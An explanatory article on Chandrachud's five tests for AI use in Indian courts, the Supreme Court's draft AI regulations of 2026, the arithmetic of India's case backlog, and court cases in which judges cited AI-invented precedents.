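# Chandrachud's Five Tests for the Use of AI in Indian Courts

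## The speech, the five tests and the draft rules for Indian courts

The five tests are conditions for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Indian courtrooms. D.Y. Chandrachud, Chief Justice of India from November 2022 to November 2024, stated them in a speech in New Delhi on 28 November 2026. A human judge must make the decision, courts must not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty, litigants must be told when a court uses AI in their case, the technology must reach people without digital access, and sensitive court data must stay secure. Chandrachud believes courtrooms should not use a tool that fails any of these tests.

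The speech has no legal force, but the Supreme Court of India is preparing rules on the same subject. On 3 June 2026 its AI Committee published the draft "Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026", which could come to govern every court in the country. Much of the draft agrees with Chandrachud's tests, but it starts from a presumption in favour of adopting AI, whereas his rule requires courts to justify each tool.

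### What Chandrachud said

Chandrachud spoke at the inaugural session of the India Law AI Tech Summit and Awards, an event for law firms, company lawyers and technology suppliers. According to Bar and Bench's *OakBridge to host India Law AI Tech Summit and Awards 2026*, an announcement from the day before, his theme was the governance of AI, public trust in it and access to the courts. Press reports are so far the only record of what he said.

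Chandrachud began by arguing that judges spend too much of their time on work that should occupy them least. He said AI could take over much of this work by transcribing hearings, translating documents, listing cases and checking filings for procedural defects. Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, quotes him as telling the audience that "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one". He argued that problems arise when people use AI for more interesting tasks, and pointed to recent Indian cases in which invented legal authorities had appeared in proceedings.

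"A human being decides and signs", Chandrachud said, and the reasons as well as the decision must belong to the judge. An appeal court can examine and overturn a judge's reasoning, but it cannot hold a language model to account in that way, and a language model has none of the duties that the Constitution places on judges. Even translation, one of the boring uses, needs a human check. According to Jagran's Hindi newspaper report *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम*, he compared an unchecked translation to a rumour about the judgment. He wanted India to build its own legal databases and AI models, and he saw a need for technology in a system with about 5.64 crore (56.4 million) pending cases and too few judges.

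Jha calls the five conditions "tests" in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, written for the legal news site Bar and Bench, while IANS calls them "guiding principles" and uses softer wording throughout.

| Subject | Jha | Prokerala (IANS) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Humans keep control over judicial decisions | Human oversight of every decision |
| Liberty | No AI-based probability scores in matters of personal liberty | Protection of individual liberty |
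| Disclosure | Litigants learn whenever a court uses AI in their cases | Transparency about the deployment of AI |
| Access | Technology reaches people without digital access | Wider access to justice |
| Data | Secure systems and sovereign databases protect sensitive court data | Strong data security safeguards |

The difference between a principle and a test matters in practice. Courts routinely weigh principles against each other, and a judge could decide that a large gain in speed justifies a small loss in transparency. A test doesn't allow that trade-off, because the result is either a pass or a fail. The seller of a bail-scoring program could also claim that it offers "protection of individual liberty" because it gets more people released, whereas a ban on probability scores excludes the program whatever its results.

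Jha's version is probably closer to what Chandrachud meant, because it quotes him as saying that "A tool that passes all five deserves a place in the courtroom", and that a tool that fails any of them does not. He would hardly have said this if he had meant the five as loose principles. According to a report in the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), whose headline translates as "Even with AI's help, judges must decide", he also ruled out using AI to grant bail or to judge whether a witness is credible, which fits a prohibition better than a general concern for liberty.

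Jha quotes only the rule joining the five conditions and paraphrases the conditions themselves, so little can be inferred from their exact wording. It is unclear from the press reports whether "whenever AI is used" was meant to cover, for example, software that schedules hearings.

### Chandrachud's record on court technology

Chandrachud is open to the use of computers in court. Before and during his time as Chief Justice, he chaired the Supreme Court's e-Committee, the judges and officials who steer the digitisation of Indian courts. The committee oversees the eCourts project, which began before he was involved. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* (Mehta and Nayak, 2026) divides the project into three phases, the first of which laid the foundations between 2007 and 2015. According to PIB, the government's press office, the project's software now includes machine learning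 and programs that read scanned text. PIB describes the adoption of AI as cautious and counts the research tools LegRAA and SUPACE among its early steps. In February 2023, a few months into Chandrachud's term, the Supreme Court began to use AI to transcribe some of its most important hearings.

After he left office, Chandrachud went well beyond the boring uses. At an International Bar Association symposium, he answered a question about countries that hand small claims and traffic offences entirely to AI. Bar and Bench's *AI-based resolution of cheque bounce cases is feasible* reports him as saying that India could consider the same for cases over cheques that fail for lack of funds, which fill the magistrates' courts. He thought automation conceivable where outcomes "do not have a very significant impact on basic or fundamental human rights". He cited Delhi's virtual courts, which had taken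 over routine traffic cases from dozens of magistrates.

He sorted other disputes by what a person stood to lose. He said housing and rent cases should stay under human supervision, since a tenant might lose a home. For motor accident compensation, he suggested that the AI's award bind the insurer, while the victim could either take the money at once or go to a judge. He reasoned that efficiency was itself a constitutional value, and that India might have to "allow for some degree of injustice within the system" because its courts would stop working if they tried to correct every error.

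That is hard to reconcile with "a human being decides and signs". The cheque-bounce example is also more serious than it sounds, because a dishonoured cheque can be a crime in India, punishable by up to two years in prison. Perhaps Chandrachud changed his mind, and the recent run of invented citations would have been a good reason to. Or he may still see room for exceptions in small money disputes but did not discuss them at the summit. None of the reports of the November speech mentions an exception, so the tests as he stated them exclude the scheme he had suggested earlier.

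The idea has support on the Supreme Court. Roy, in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*, reports that Bagchi, a sitting judge, proposed AI courts that would work around the clock on divorces by mutual consent. Bagchi also wanted AI to take over applications for an early hearing and procedural directions. The current Chief Justice, Surya Kant, spoke about AI more generally on 21 November 2026, a week before Chandrachud's speech. Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026) reports his argument that a ban would drive the use of AI underground, where institutions could hardly guide or examine it.

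### Which courts, and who can bind them

India has a single hierarchy of courts, with the Supreme Court in New Delhi at the top. Below it are 25 High Courts, each responsible for a state or a group of states and territories, and below each High Court are the district courts, where most civil and criminal cases begin. Alongside these courts, tribunals decide particular kinds of dispute, such as tax or company matters, and statutory commissions decide others, such as consumer complaints.

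Under article 141 of the Constitution, the law that the Supreme Court declares in its judgments binds every other court. A speech does not have this force, and a retired Chief Justice can no longer write judgments or issue administrative orders to a court registry. The five tests can therefore influence Indian courts only by persuasion, for instance if the people now finishing the draft Regulations draw on them.

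Administration works differently from precedent. Each High Court runs the district courts in its territory, but the Supreme Court does not run the High Courts. A national rulebook on court software therefore needs the cooperation of 26 institutions, which explains much of the draft's structure.

### Language models and why they invent things

Much of the present worry comes from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model learns from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. It then writes by adding one small piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions, but it still produces text in the same basic way, which doesn't involve checking a register of judgments.

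This is how a model hallucinates, or produces plausible output that is false. Legal citations are easy to hallucinate because they follow a strict pattern (the names of the parties, a year, the abbreviation of a law report, a page number) and a model has seen many of them. It can produce a new citation that fits the pattern perfectly but refers to no real case. Developers can make imaginary cases much rarer by connecting the model to a database of real judgments and having it work from the text it finds there, but the model may still misreport what a real judgment contains. In his speech, Chandrachud mentioned both nonexistent judgments and made-up passages attributed to genuine Supreme Court rulings. A reader who checks only that a case exists will miss the made-up passages.

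AI presents false statements in the same assured tone as true ones. Hindustan Times reports that Surya Kant also cautioned that a fluent and convincing answer on a point of law can be inaccurate.

The draft Regulations define hallucination to include both fabricated precedents and misstatements of real ones. Their definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers and generates predictions, recommendations or decisions from data, so it includes a statistical program that scores an accused person's chance of absconding as well as a chatbot. General-purpose software is excluded unless it contains AI or depends on it, so an ordinary word processor is exempt but may not be if it has a built-in writing assistant.

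### The draft Regulations

Invented case law was a large part of the reason for drafting the rules. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court and several High Courts had complained of non-existent precedents, some of which had influenced judgments. Supreme Court judges had also pressed for more AI in translation and legal search, and the draft aims both to curb invented case law and to expand these uses.

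The public initially had until 20 June to comment. On 16 June a second notice, the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), moved the deadline to 15 July, citing the volume of responses and requests for more time. In its response, the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in that court, urged caution in deploying AI, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

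The text was apparently still a draft in late November 2026. Jagran's Hindi explainer on how AI is changing Indian courts described it as a draft on 24 November, and Chandrachud spoke of draft regulations four days later.

The draft has 57 regulations and applies to AI in any judicial, adjudicatory or administrative function of the Supreme Court, the High Courts and all other courts, including tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes. It distinguishes adjudicatory functions from administrative ones. An adjudicatory function applies law to facts to settle someone's rights, liabilities, status or obligations, and includes hearing a suit, recording evidence and passing sentence. Every other function is administrative, such as registering cases, preparing the daily list, issuing summonses and checking filings for defects. Tools for administrative work can get faster approval and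 lighter checks.

After final adoption, the Chief Justice of India would set the date on which the rules take effect in the Supreme Court. The chief justice of each High Court would set the date for that court and for the courts and tribunals in its territory, and could bring different provisions into force on different dates. Because the draft sets no deadline for the High Courts to act, a litigant in one state might have a right to know about AI in their case years before a litigant in a neighbouring state.

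The draft rules would create a permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court, with the power to set minimum standards for all courts. It would have at least twelve members, six of them judges: two from the Supreme Court, two chief justices of High Courts and two other High Court judges. The other members would include an official from the electronics and IT ministry, experts in finance and cybersecurity, at least one advocate and the professor who heads the AI field at the National Judicial Academy. The Chief Justice of India would nominate nearly all the members.

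The Supreme Court and every High Court would also have an AI Committee of at least three judges, supported by a secretariat under an officer of district-judge rank. These committees would do most of the practical work, approving tools for their own courts and handling incidents. Before approving a tool, they would assess in writing its training data, security, explainability, and risks of bias and hallucination. Tools that courts already use would go through a compliance review within a year of the start date. At the Supreme Court, the division of authority is unclear because both the Apex Body and the court's own AI Committee would have the power to approve a tool.

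Chandrachud made two proposals at the summit beyond the five tests, and the draft meets one of them. According to Andhrajyothy, he wanted AI training for district judges, which the draft provides for. He also wanted independent organisations to check the AI systems. The draft instead requires "in-house" audits at least once a year and bars courts from handing source code, algorithms or datasets to an outside party for an audit elsewhere. This protects confidential material, but it also means that the institution that chose a tool, and may have paid a lot for it, oversees the assessment of whether it works, even though another regulation calls for independent oversight of high-risk uses.

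### A presumption in favour of AI

Three of the draft's general principles govern how willing a court should be to adopt a tool. One of them, Regulation 12, requires the use of AI to be proportionate to the nature, complexity and risk of the task. Where personal liberty or another legal right is at greater risk, stronger safeguards apply, including mandatory human review. Software that sorts incoming files, for example, needs less supervision than software that summarises the evidence against an accused person.

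Regulation 16 requires every court to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, cuts delay or makes administration more efficient. The presumption is in favour of responsible adoption unless someone proves otherwise. AI may not replace people as decision-makers or predict the outcome of a dispute. An authority that refuses or restricts a tool must record its reasons in writing, and the restriction must be reasonable and no wider than the concern behind it. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", adds that, all else being equal, courts should prefer active and responsible adoption to holding back.

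Suppose a foreign company offers a translation program that runs on servers abroad. It fails Chandrachud's condition on secure court data, so his rule would bar it however good its translations are. An AI Committee working under the draft would have to look for a narrower limit, such as keeping case files away from the program but still letting the court use it to translate judgments that are already public. If the committee refused the program outright, it would have to explain in writing why the narrower limit was not enough.

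The draft's approach rules out fewer useful tools, which matters to a court with a huge backlog. Its weakness is that it relies on somebody noticing the problem and having the evidence and standing to press it. An understaffed registry will find it easier to approve a tool than to write a defensible refusal. The word "demonstrably" and the assessment before approval offer some protection, provided that committees demand real proof of benefit rather than accept a supplier's brochure. Under Chandrachud's rule, an objector needs to show only one failure.

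His rule has its own difficulty, because several of the tests concern how a court uses a tool more than the tool itself. The same language model passes if a judge uses it to find old cases and then reads them, but fails if a judge lets it write the reasons for a verdict. "A place in the courtroom" would therefore have to mean a place for a particular use. The draft handles this better because it approves a tool for a stated purpose and requires separate approval for any use beyond that.

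The draft rules are also closer to the speech than the presumption suggests. Regulation 20 lists prohibitions that no authority may relax, including those on decisions by algorithm alone and the risk scoring of individuals. On those two matters the draft is as strict as the speech. Elsewhere, a chief justice may relax or modify the rules for a particular court or system, with written reasons and within the draft's general principles. The duties to inform litigants and many of the detailed safeguards for data could therefore vary from one High Court to the next.

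## Whether AI can reduce 5.64 crore pending cases

If AI saved judges time on routine work, India's backlog would probably grow more slowly. It is unlikely to shrink much unless courts also deal with missing witnesses, repeated adjournments and the flow of new cases. In the press reports, Chandrachud neither promises that AI would clear the backlog nor explains how AI would reduce it.

### Where the figures come from

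According to Jagran, Chandrachud took the figure of 5.64 crore from the law minister's statement to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026) dates the statement to 23 July. The minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, took his figures from the National Judicial Data Grid, an official database of Indian court cases. A few days later he gave the lower house, the Lok Sabha, a breakdown for 28 July, which Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases* (2026) reproduces. A parliamentary reply by the Ministry of Law and Justice (2025) gives the figures for the same day a year earlier.

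| Courts | Pending, 28 July 2025 | Pending, 28 July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 86,844 | 92,755 | 5,911 |
| High Courts | 6,332,256 | 6,467,391 | 135,135 |
| District and subordinate courts | 46,669,624 | 49,916,653 | 3,247,029 |
| Total | 53,088,724 | 56,476,799 | 3,388,075 |

The district courts hold 88% of the cases and account for nearly all of the growth. About 77% of their pending cases are criminal, according to Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India*, and one in ten has been pending for more than ten years.

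The counts are a little rough. Thyagarajan, in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*, reports that a reply to the Rajya Sabha put the Supreme Court's backlog at 95,936 on 28 July 2026, about 3,000 more than the figure given to the Lok Sabha, though the difference hardly affects the total. Jha reports that another speaker at Chandrachud's summit, Lalit Bhasin of the Society of Indian Law Firms, said pending cases had crossed six crore, but the official figures don't support this.

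Chandrachud also said that India has 15 judges per million people and that a district judge carries 2,200 cases on average. Both numbers match the India Justice Report 2025, which ranks the states on how well they deliver justice. BOOM's *Too Few Judges, Too Many Cases* (2025) includes them in its summary of that report, along with a legal aid spending figure that he also used.

His three figures are not quite consistent. Fifteen judges per million people comes to about 21,000 judges, and Common Cause's *The State of the Judiciary* puts the exact number at 21,285 in January 2025. If they shared 56.4 million cases equally, each would have about 2,650. The figure of 2,200 cases per judge is lower partly because it covers only the district courts, leaving out the millions of cases before roughly 750 High Court judges. It is also older, and the district courts' backlog has grown from about 45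 million cases at the start of 2025 to nearly 50 million now. Each of these differences explains about half of the gap.

The workload of a district judge has grown since the India Justice Report. Meghwal told Parliament in December 2025 that 4,855 of the 25,886 posts in the district judiciary were vacant, according to the Arunachal Times (2025). That leaves 21,031 judges, with about 2,370 cases each at July 2026 levels.

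### From saved time to decided cases

The argument that AI can reduce the backlog needs four premises:

1. Judges spend a lot of their time on routine work.
2. AI can do that work.
3. Judges turn the time they save into decisions.
4. The extra decisions are enough to overtake new filings.

Jagran reports that Chandrachud said translation, transcription and checks for defects take up most of judges' time. The reports mention no survey behind this, and it is probably an exaggeration, because registry staff do most of the checking for defects. Transcription is a better example, because a trial judge often dictates a witness's answers to a typist while everyone else waits. Staff shortages may also push clerical work onto judges. Common Cause puts vacancies among High Court staff at around 25%, and Data For India mentions a lack of stenographers and law clerks.

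The Supreme Court of India's annual report, *Indian Judiciary* (2025), describes AI already in use for transcription and translation in several Indian languages, and a pilot in electronic filing. These tools can help with the backlog only to the extent that they save more time than people spend checking their output. A judge who saves 40 minutes on a transcript but spends 25 minutes correcting it gains 15 minutes. Some uses save no time on pending cases. Translating a finished judgment, for example, lets more people read it, but the case has already left the backlog.

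Whether the time AI saves leads to more decisions depends on what is delaying the cases. According to Data For India, most pending cases in the district courts are at the stage where witnesses appear, and the causes of delay include absent witnesses, absent judges and excessive adjournments. Better transcripts don't help when a hearing doesn't take place, but software for listing cases could do more. For instance, it could warn the court that a witness hasn't been served a summons, so that the court can give the slot to a case that is ready.

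Statistical studies of Indian courts give another reason for doubt. *Decision time*, a study of more than 1,700 district courts between 2010 and 2018, measured the median number of days a court took to decide a case. The type of court and the nature of its cases predicted speed well, but the number of judges and the days they worked did not. Judges in the slow courts had fewer cases each than judges in the fast ones. Data For India cites a 2018 analysis by the research group Daksh that found only a weak link between the number of judges and the share of incoming cases a court clears.

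AI that saves a judge an hour a day is much like an extra hour of judge time, so if extra judge time does little, the AI should do little too. But the evidence that extra judge time does little is weaker than it looks, because governments may send more judges to slow courts, which would hide the judges' effect. A court that works through its oldest cases will also look slow by the measure in *Decision time*, since each of those cases took years to decide. It would be surprising if more judge time made no difference in courts where a fifth of the posts are empty.

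Some causes of delay are beyond the reach of any court software:

- **Vacancies.** About a third of High Court posts and a fifth of district posts had no judge in early 2025. Filling the 4,855 district vacancies would add 23% to the number of district judges, more than AI is likely to add in saved time. At the top, Parliament has been creating new posts. ANI's *SC Judges Strength Bill Passed in Rajya Sabha* (2026) reports a bill to raise the Supreme Court from 34 judges to 38, after Surya Kant wrote to the prime minister about a yearly gap of 10,000 cases.
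- **Buildings.** Bihar and Uttar Pradesh average two court complexes per district, and Andhra Pradesh has 14. More than half of the cases in Bihar's district courts are over five years old.
- **Government litigation.** Governments brought 73% of the appeals that the Supreme Court admitted, according to research that Data For India cites, and in tax matters they won fewer than half. The simplest remedy is for governments to appeal less often.

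In August 2026, Supreme Court judge Dipankar Datta said that the judiciary gets the blame for the backlog but is not solely responsible for it (Bakshi, 2026, *'Judiciary Alone Blamed For Case Pendency'*).

### The arithmetic of the backlog

Over any period, the change in the backlog equals the number of cases filed minus the number decided. Delhi High Court's *Institution, Disposal and Pendency of Cases During the Month of July, 2026* (2026) reports that the court began the month with 125,200 pending cases, received 7,672 and decided 6,264, so its backlog grew by 1,408 to 126,608.

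The table below repeats the calculation for three sets of courts and for the whole country, then shows the results if AI let them decide 5% or 10% more cases while filings stayed the same. The Bihar figures come from Patna High Court's *Case Clearance Rate (C.C.R.) in District Courts of Bihar* (2025), and the Gujarat figures from Gujarat High Court's *Yearwise Case Clearance Rate (CCR) of High Court of Gujarat*.

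| Courts and period | Filed | Decided | Change in backlog | With 5% more decisions | With 10% more decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi High Court, July 2026 | 7,672 | 6,264 | +1,408 | +1,095 | +782 |
| Bihar district courts, January to November 2025 | 841,852 | 755,712 | +86,140 | +48,354 | +10,569 |
| Gujarat district courts, 2025 | 2,546,106 | 2,472,884 | +73,222 | −50,422 | −174,066 |
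| India, one year (rough estimate) | 23.9 million | 20.5 million | +3.4 million | +2.4 million | +1.3 million |

A modest gain would stop the backlog from growing in Gujarat, where the courts nearly keep up with new cases. In Bihar and Delhi, the backlog would still grow, though more slowly, even if the courts decided 10% more cases.

The national row rests on weaker data. The growth of 3.4 million is official, but estimating filings and decisions from it requires the clearance rate, the number of cases decided as a percentage of the number filed. *Judiciary Snapshot* (2026), from Know More India, an anonymous website that copies from the National Judicial Data Grid, put the rate at 85.8% for a single month in early 2026. At that rate, the backlog grows by 14.2% of filings, so growth of 3.4 million implies about 23.9 million filings a year. This seems to be the right order of magnitude. Pimpalkhare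 (2025), in *Judicial efficiency*, reports that the district courts disposed of 13.4 million cases in 2024 and left 10.5 million pending. They had more than 40 million pending in all, so these figures apparently cover only cases filed that year, which would put filings at about 24 million.

On this estimate, Indian courts need to decide about 16.5% more cases just to stop the backlog from growing. To achieve this, AI would have to cut the judge time spent on an average case by 14%. A judge with a six-hour working day would have to save 51 minutes a day, after subtracting time spent checking the AI's output, and use all of it to decide cases. The 10% scenario would still require saving 33 minutes a day.

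The Wire's *5 crore cases and counting*, an article on the India Justice Report, gives much better clearance rates for 2024: 96% in the district courts and 94% in the High Courts. At 96%, the district courts would need only 4.2% more decisions to stop their backlog from growing, or about 14 more minutes a day from each judge. If they decided 10% more cases, with 24 million filings a year, the backlog would fall by about 1.3 million a year and still take about 37 years to clear.

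However, the 2024 rate is hard to reconcile with the growth in pending cases since then. If the district courts were still clearing 96% of new cases, an increase of 3.2 million pending cases in a year would imply 81 million filings, which is far too many. Either clearance has got worse or courts have been adding older cases to the database. The Wire's article also cited a forecast that the High Courts would have about 6.1 million pending cases by 2030, but they already have more than that.

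### Whether technology has made courts faster

The government believes AI has reduced the backlog. IANS's *e-Courts Mission Mode Project speeds up disposal of cases* (2026) describes a government factsheet that credits the eCourts project with transforming a paper-based judiciary. According to the factsheet, filings and disposals have both nearly tripled since 2014, and courts dispose of more cases each year than they receive.

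The last claim doesn't fit the government's own figures for the backlog. If courts decided more cases than they received every year, the backlog would fall unless old cases were being added to the count. It rose by 80% in the decade to the end of 2025, according to Data For India, which found that filings exceeded disposals in most years from 2018 to 2025. The government that published the factsheet also funds the project and has an interest in its success. Even if disposals did triple, a comparison of 2014 with today cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of the project's online filing, virtual hearings and digital records, or from those of new judges or simpler cases.

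A high number of disposals also may not mean a smaller backlog. According to the Supreme Court's annual report, five rounds of lok adalats in Uttar Pradesh, sessions at which people settle disputes without a full trial, disposed of 50.3 million cases in 2024–25. That is about as many as are pending in all of India's district courts combined. Uttar Pradesh's district courts have only about 11 million pending cases, so most of the 50.3 million were probably disputes that had never reached a court. If a supplier or a ministry says that AI has increased disposals, the first question is whether those cases came out of the backlog.

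Critics of court technology sometimes rely on equally weak evidence. The Wire argues that technology is not enough because the backlog kept rising despite the push for electronic filing. That conclusion may well be right, but the rising backlog doesn't show that the technology had no effect, since the backlog might have risen faster without it. Much of the growth in the district courts came between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, when the pandemic kept them from working normally.

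A proper test would give an AI tool to some courts before others, preferably in random order, and compare how many old cases each group decided per judge. Counting hours saved or pages transcribed would not be enough, although suppliers can report those figures more easily. The draft Regulations could make such a test easier because the High Courts could start at different times. If a few High Courts agreed on an order in advance, India could learn whether transcription helps courts decide cases faster before paying for it everywhere.

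### More filings

The table holds filings constant while decisions rise, which may overstate how much AI would reduce the backlog. Lawyers and litigants can use language models too. A petition that once took a lawyer two days may now take an afternoon, so people will file some claims that used to be too expensive to bring, and appealing will be cheaper for losing parties. Judges still have to read these filings, which may also be longer.

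New filings can quickly outpace gains in the number of cases decided, as they did in Gujarat. Its district courts decided 34% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, a far larger increase than courts should expect from transcription software. But filings rose by 40%, and the clearance rate fell from 101% to 97%. The figures do not show why filings rose, so they do not prove that AI drafting was responsible.

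Orissa High Court's *Institution, Disposal, Pendency and Case Clearance Rate in the District Courts* (2026) attributes a rise in Odisha's criminal filings in January 2026 to 5,535 traffic cases that began with automatic fines based on camera images. The authorities, not litigants, automated this process. A camera can produce cases day and night, and each one that nobody settles needs a court's attention.

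More filings aren't always bad. Some will come from people with good claims who could not afford a lawyer before, and more of these people would file if courts met Chandrachud's condition that technology reach those without digital access. A court could then serve the public better while its backlog grew, so the size of the backlog is a poor measure of success on its own. It helps to track the age of the cases too. About 81,000 cases in the district courts and almost as many in the High Courts are more than 30 years old.

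Chandrachud's tests rule out the fastest way to cut the number of pending cases, which would be to let software decide large numbers of petty cases, such as those over bounced cheques. Automated decisions would also do little directly for the oldest cases, where the parties may still be waiting for a witness.

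## Routine court work and the errors AI brings into it

Chandrachud presumably prefers the "boring" uses of AI because a mistake in a transcript or a hearing list is easier to notice, and does less harm, than a mistake in deciding a case. That is true of much of a court registry's work. But the two failures he described at the summit involved legal research, which is also fairly routine. According to Jagran, he cited a trial court in Andhra Pradesh and a tribunal that had both relied on made-up precedents. Nothing in the published rulings suggests that either asked an AI to decide the case. Jha's report of the speech includes research among the tasks that AI should assist with.

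### Administrative and adjudicatory work

Regulation 3 of the Supreme Court of India's draft comes closest to a legal definition of routine work. It separates adjudicatory functions from administrative ones and gives examples of each. Chandrachud's boring tasks fall into both categories. The draft names listing and defect checks as administrative. Transcription can be either, because the draft counts recording evidence as adjudicatory, and that includes transcribing a witness's testimony. Translation is in neither list. Translating a judgment for a court website is presumably administrative, but translating a witness statement that a judge relies on is part of deciding the case.

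Regulation 19 gives eleven examples of permitted uses. Each needs prior written approval, and nominated officers must supervise the tool and verify its output. For some uses, the draft adds a more specific human check.

| Permitted use | Specific check |
|---|---|
| Managing cases, finding defects in new filings, preparing hearing lists, setting priorities | None |
| Transcribing proceedings | An officer reviews the transcript and certifies its accuracy |
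| Translating judgments, orders, pleadings and other documents | A person verifies accuracy and fidelity to the original |
| Legal research, finding precedents, verifying citations, summarising documents | None |
| Help with filing, defect scrutiny, records, allocating judicial resources | None |
| Chatbots that explain services and procedure | Human oversight of how they work |
| Accessibility services, such as text-to-speech and Braille | None |
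| Checking documents for authenticity and fraud in administrative work | A person reviews every output before anyone acts on it |
| Removing identities from published judgments and records | None |
| Analysing court performance and the backlog | None |
| Generating notices, summonses and standard forms | None |

Strangely, legal research has no specific check, even though invented case law had much to do with the drafting of the rules. Errors in some of the more mundane tasks can also do lasting harm. If a program overlooks a rape victim's name when redacting a judgment, the court may publish it, and correcting the website won't remove copies already made. If a program puts an old address on a summons, the person summoned may miss the hearing without knowing about it and then face an arrest warrant.

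### What the tools do

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice names four tools in its account of Indian courts: SUVAS for translation, SUPACE for summaries and legal research, the commercial platform Nyaay AI, and Adalat AI, from a non-profit organisation. Independent measurements of their accuracy in Indian courtrooms are scarce, so it is hard to apply a rule that favours tools which "demonstrably" help.

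Transcription is probably the most developed use of AI in routine court work. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) describes live transcripts of Constitution Bench hearings, where five or more Supreme Court judges decide major constitutional questions, and software that records witness testimony in trial courts. The Supreme Court has used TERES, a commercial service, for its transcripts. Adalat AI works mainly in trial courts, and the Kerala High Court told its district courts to use it for witness testimony from November 2025. These programs turn speech into likely words, use context to choose between words that sound alike, and show a draft that a person can correct.

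The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It gives every word the same weight. If a witness speaks 5,000 words and the program's only mistake is to turn "I did not see him" into "I did see him", the error rate is only 0.02%, but the sentence now means the opposite of what the witness said. Indian criminal procedure already provides for the court to read testimony back to the witness, who is the person most likely to notice such an error.

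The Supreme Court introduced SUVAS in 2019 to translate English judgments into other Indian languages. Human translators compare its drafts with the originals. Legal English gives many ordinary words special meanings. For example, "Leave granted" at the start of a Supreme Court judgment means that the court has given permission to appeal, but a program that uses the everyday sense of "leave" will translate the phrase into Hindi as approval of a holiday.

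That mistake is harmless because it is obviously absurd. Dropping "unless" from a condition is much worse because the translation still reads well. This helps explain Chandrachud's remark that an unchecked translation is like a rumour about the judgment. A rumour may be true, but the listener can't check it and nobody stands behind it. The people who most need the translation can't read the English, and if a tenant misses an appeal deadline because the Telugu version gives the wrong date, the English original will still be authoritative.

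Courts also need translations into English, because trial courts often take evidence in a regional language while the Supreme Court and the High Courts work mainly in English. An appeal judge from another state may read a witness's words only in translation, so a translation error can enter the judgment. This is more dangerous than the error in Chandrachud's comparison, which is about readers who misunderstand a decision.

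Checking filings for defects is a more modest use of AI. The Supreme Court's registry worked with the engineering institute IIT Madras on a prototype and gave about 200 lawyers access to it. Such a program extracts the text of a filing, compares it with the court's requirements, and lists problems for someone to fix, such as a missing signature or an unreadable annexure. A false alarm can do harm because a case with outstanding defects may not reach a judge. This matters much more in an urgent application to stop a demolition than in a dispute over an old contract.

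In 2021 the Supreme Court unveiled SUPACE, a tool meant to read case files, extract facts and dates, and help judges find relevant precedents. It was still experimental in 2025. Some judges have used other tools in the meantime. In March 2023, according to DW, a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court paused a bail hearing to ask ChatGPT a question. Approving a good research tool therefore solves only part of the problem, because a judge can still open a different one on a phone.

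### The trial court in Andhra Pradesh

The Andhra Pradesh case, Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao, began as a property dispute in Vijayawada. The trial court sent an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects property on a court's behalf, to find out whether the disputed land lay within a plot that one of the defendants had bought. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the commissioner's report, alleging that he had colluded with the other side and had not taken a surveyor with him, even though the High Court had directed that he should.

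On 19 August 2025 the judge refused. She reasoned that the report was one piece of evidence among others, that the defendants could challenge it at trial, and that they had not proved collusion. She cited four precedents, none of which exists. One was dated 1071, which may have been a slip for 1971 but should have prompted someone to check the citation.

The defendants could not find the four judgments and went to the High Court, which asked the judge to explain. The Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025* records her answer. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had copied the references it displayed into her order in good faith. When she later searched the law journals and official databases, she could not find the judgments either.

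The High Court accepted her explanation and upheld her order on 21 January 2026. It reasoned that if a judge states and applies the law correctly, a false citation alone is no ground for setting the order aside. An appeal court would step in only if the legal principle was wrong, or if the false rulings had led the judge to misapply it.

The defendants then went to the Supreme Court of India, where Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took a much harsher view. In an interim order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), they declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not an error in decision-making, and that legal consequences would follow. They barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report in the meantime. They also called in the government's two most senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India, which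 regulates advocates, and appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist them.

"Misconduct" seems a severe word for a junior judge who admitted her mistake and apparently meant no harm. The High Court's approach is also how appeal courts usually treat a bad citation, because a bad citation doesn't necessarily make the result wrong. Its weakness is that the appeal court must guess whether the judge would have reasoned the same way without the fake citations.

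### The tribunal

The tribunal Chandrachud mentioned was almost certainly the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai, which handles corporate insolvency, though none of the press reports names it. The same two Supreme Court judges overturned one of its orders on 2 July 2026 in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr*. That case involved both kinds of fabrication Chandrachud had described, invented judgments and invented passages.

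Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to a company that stopped repaying it. Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loan, so the bank asked the tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against Essel, and the tribunal agreed in August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that the guarantee had lapsed. In September 2025 the appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal and repeated six of the tribunal's citations without noticing anything wrong, but the Supreme Court looked up all six.

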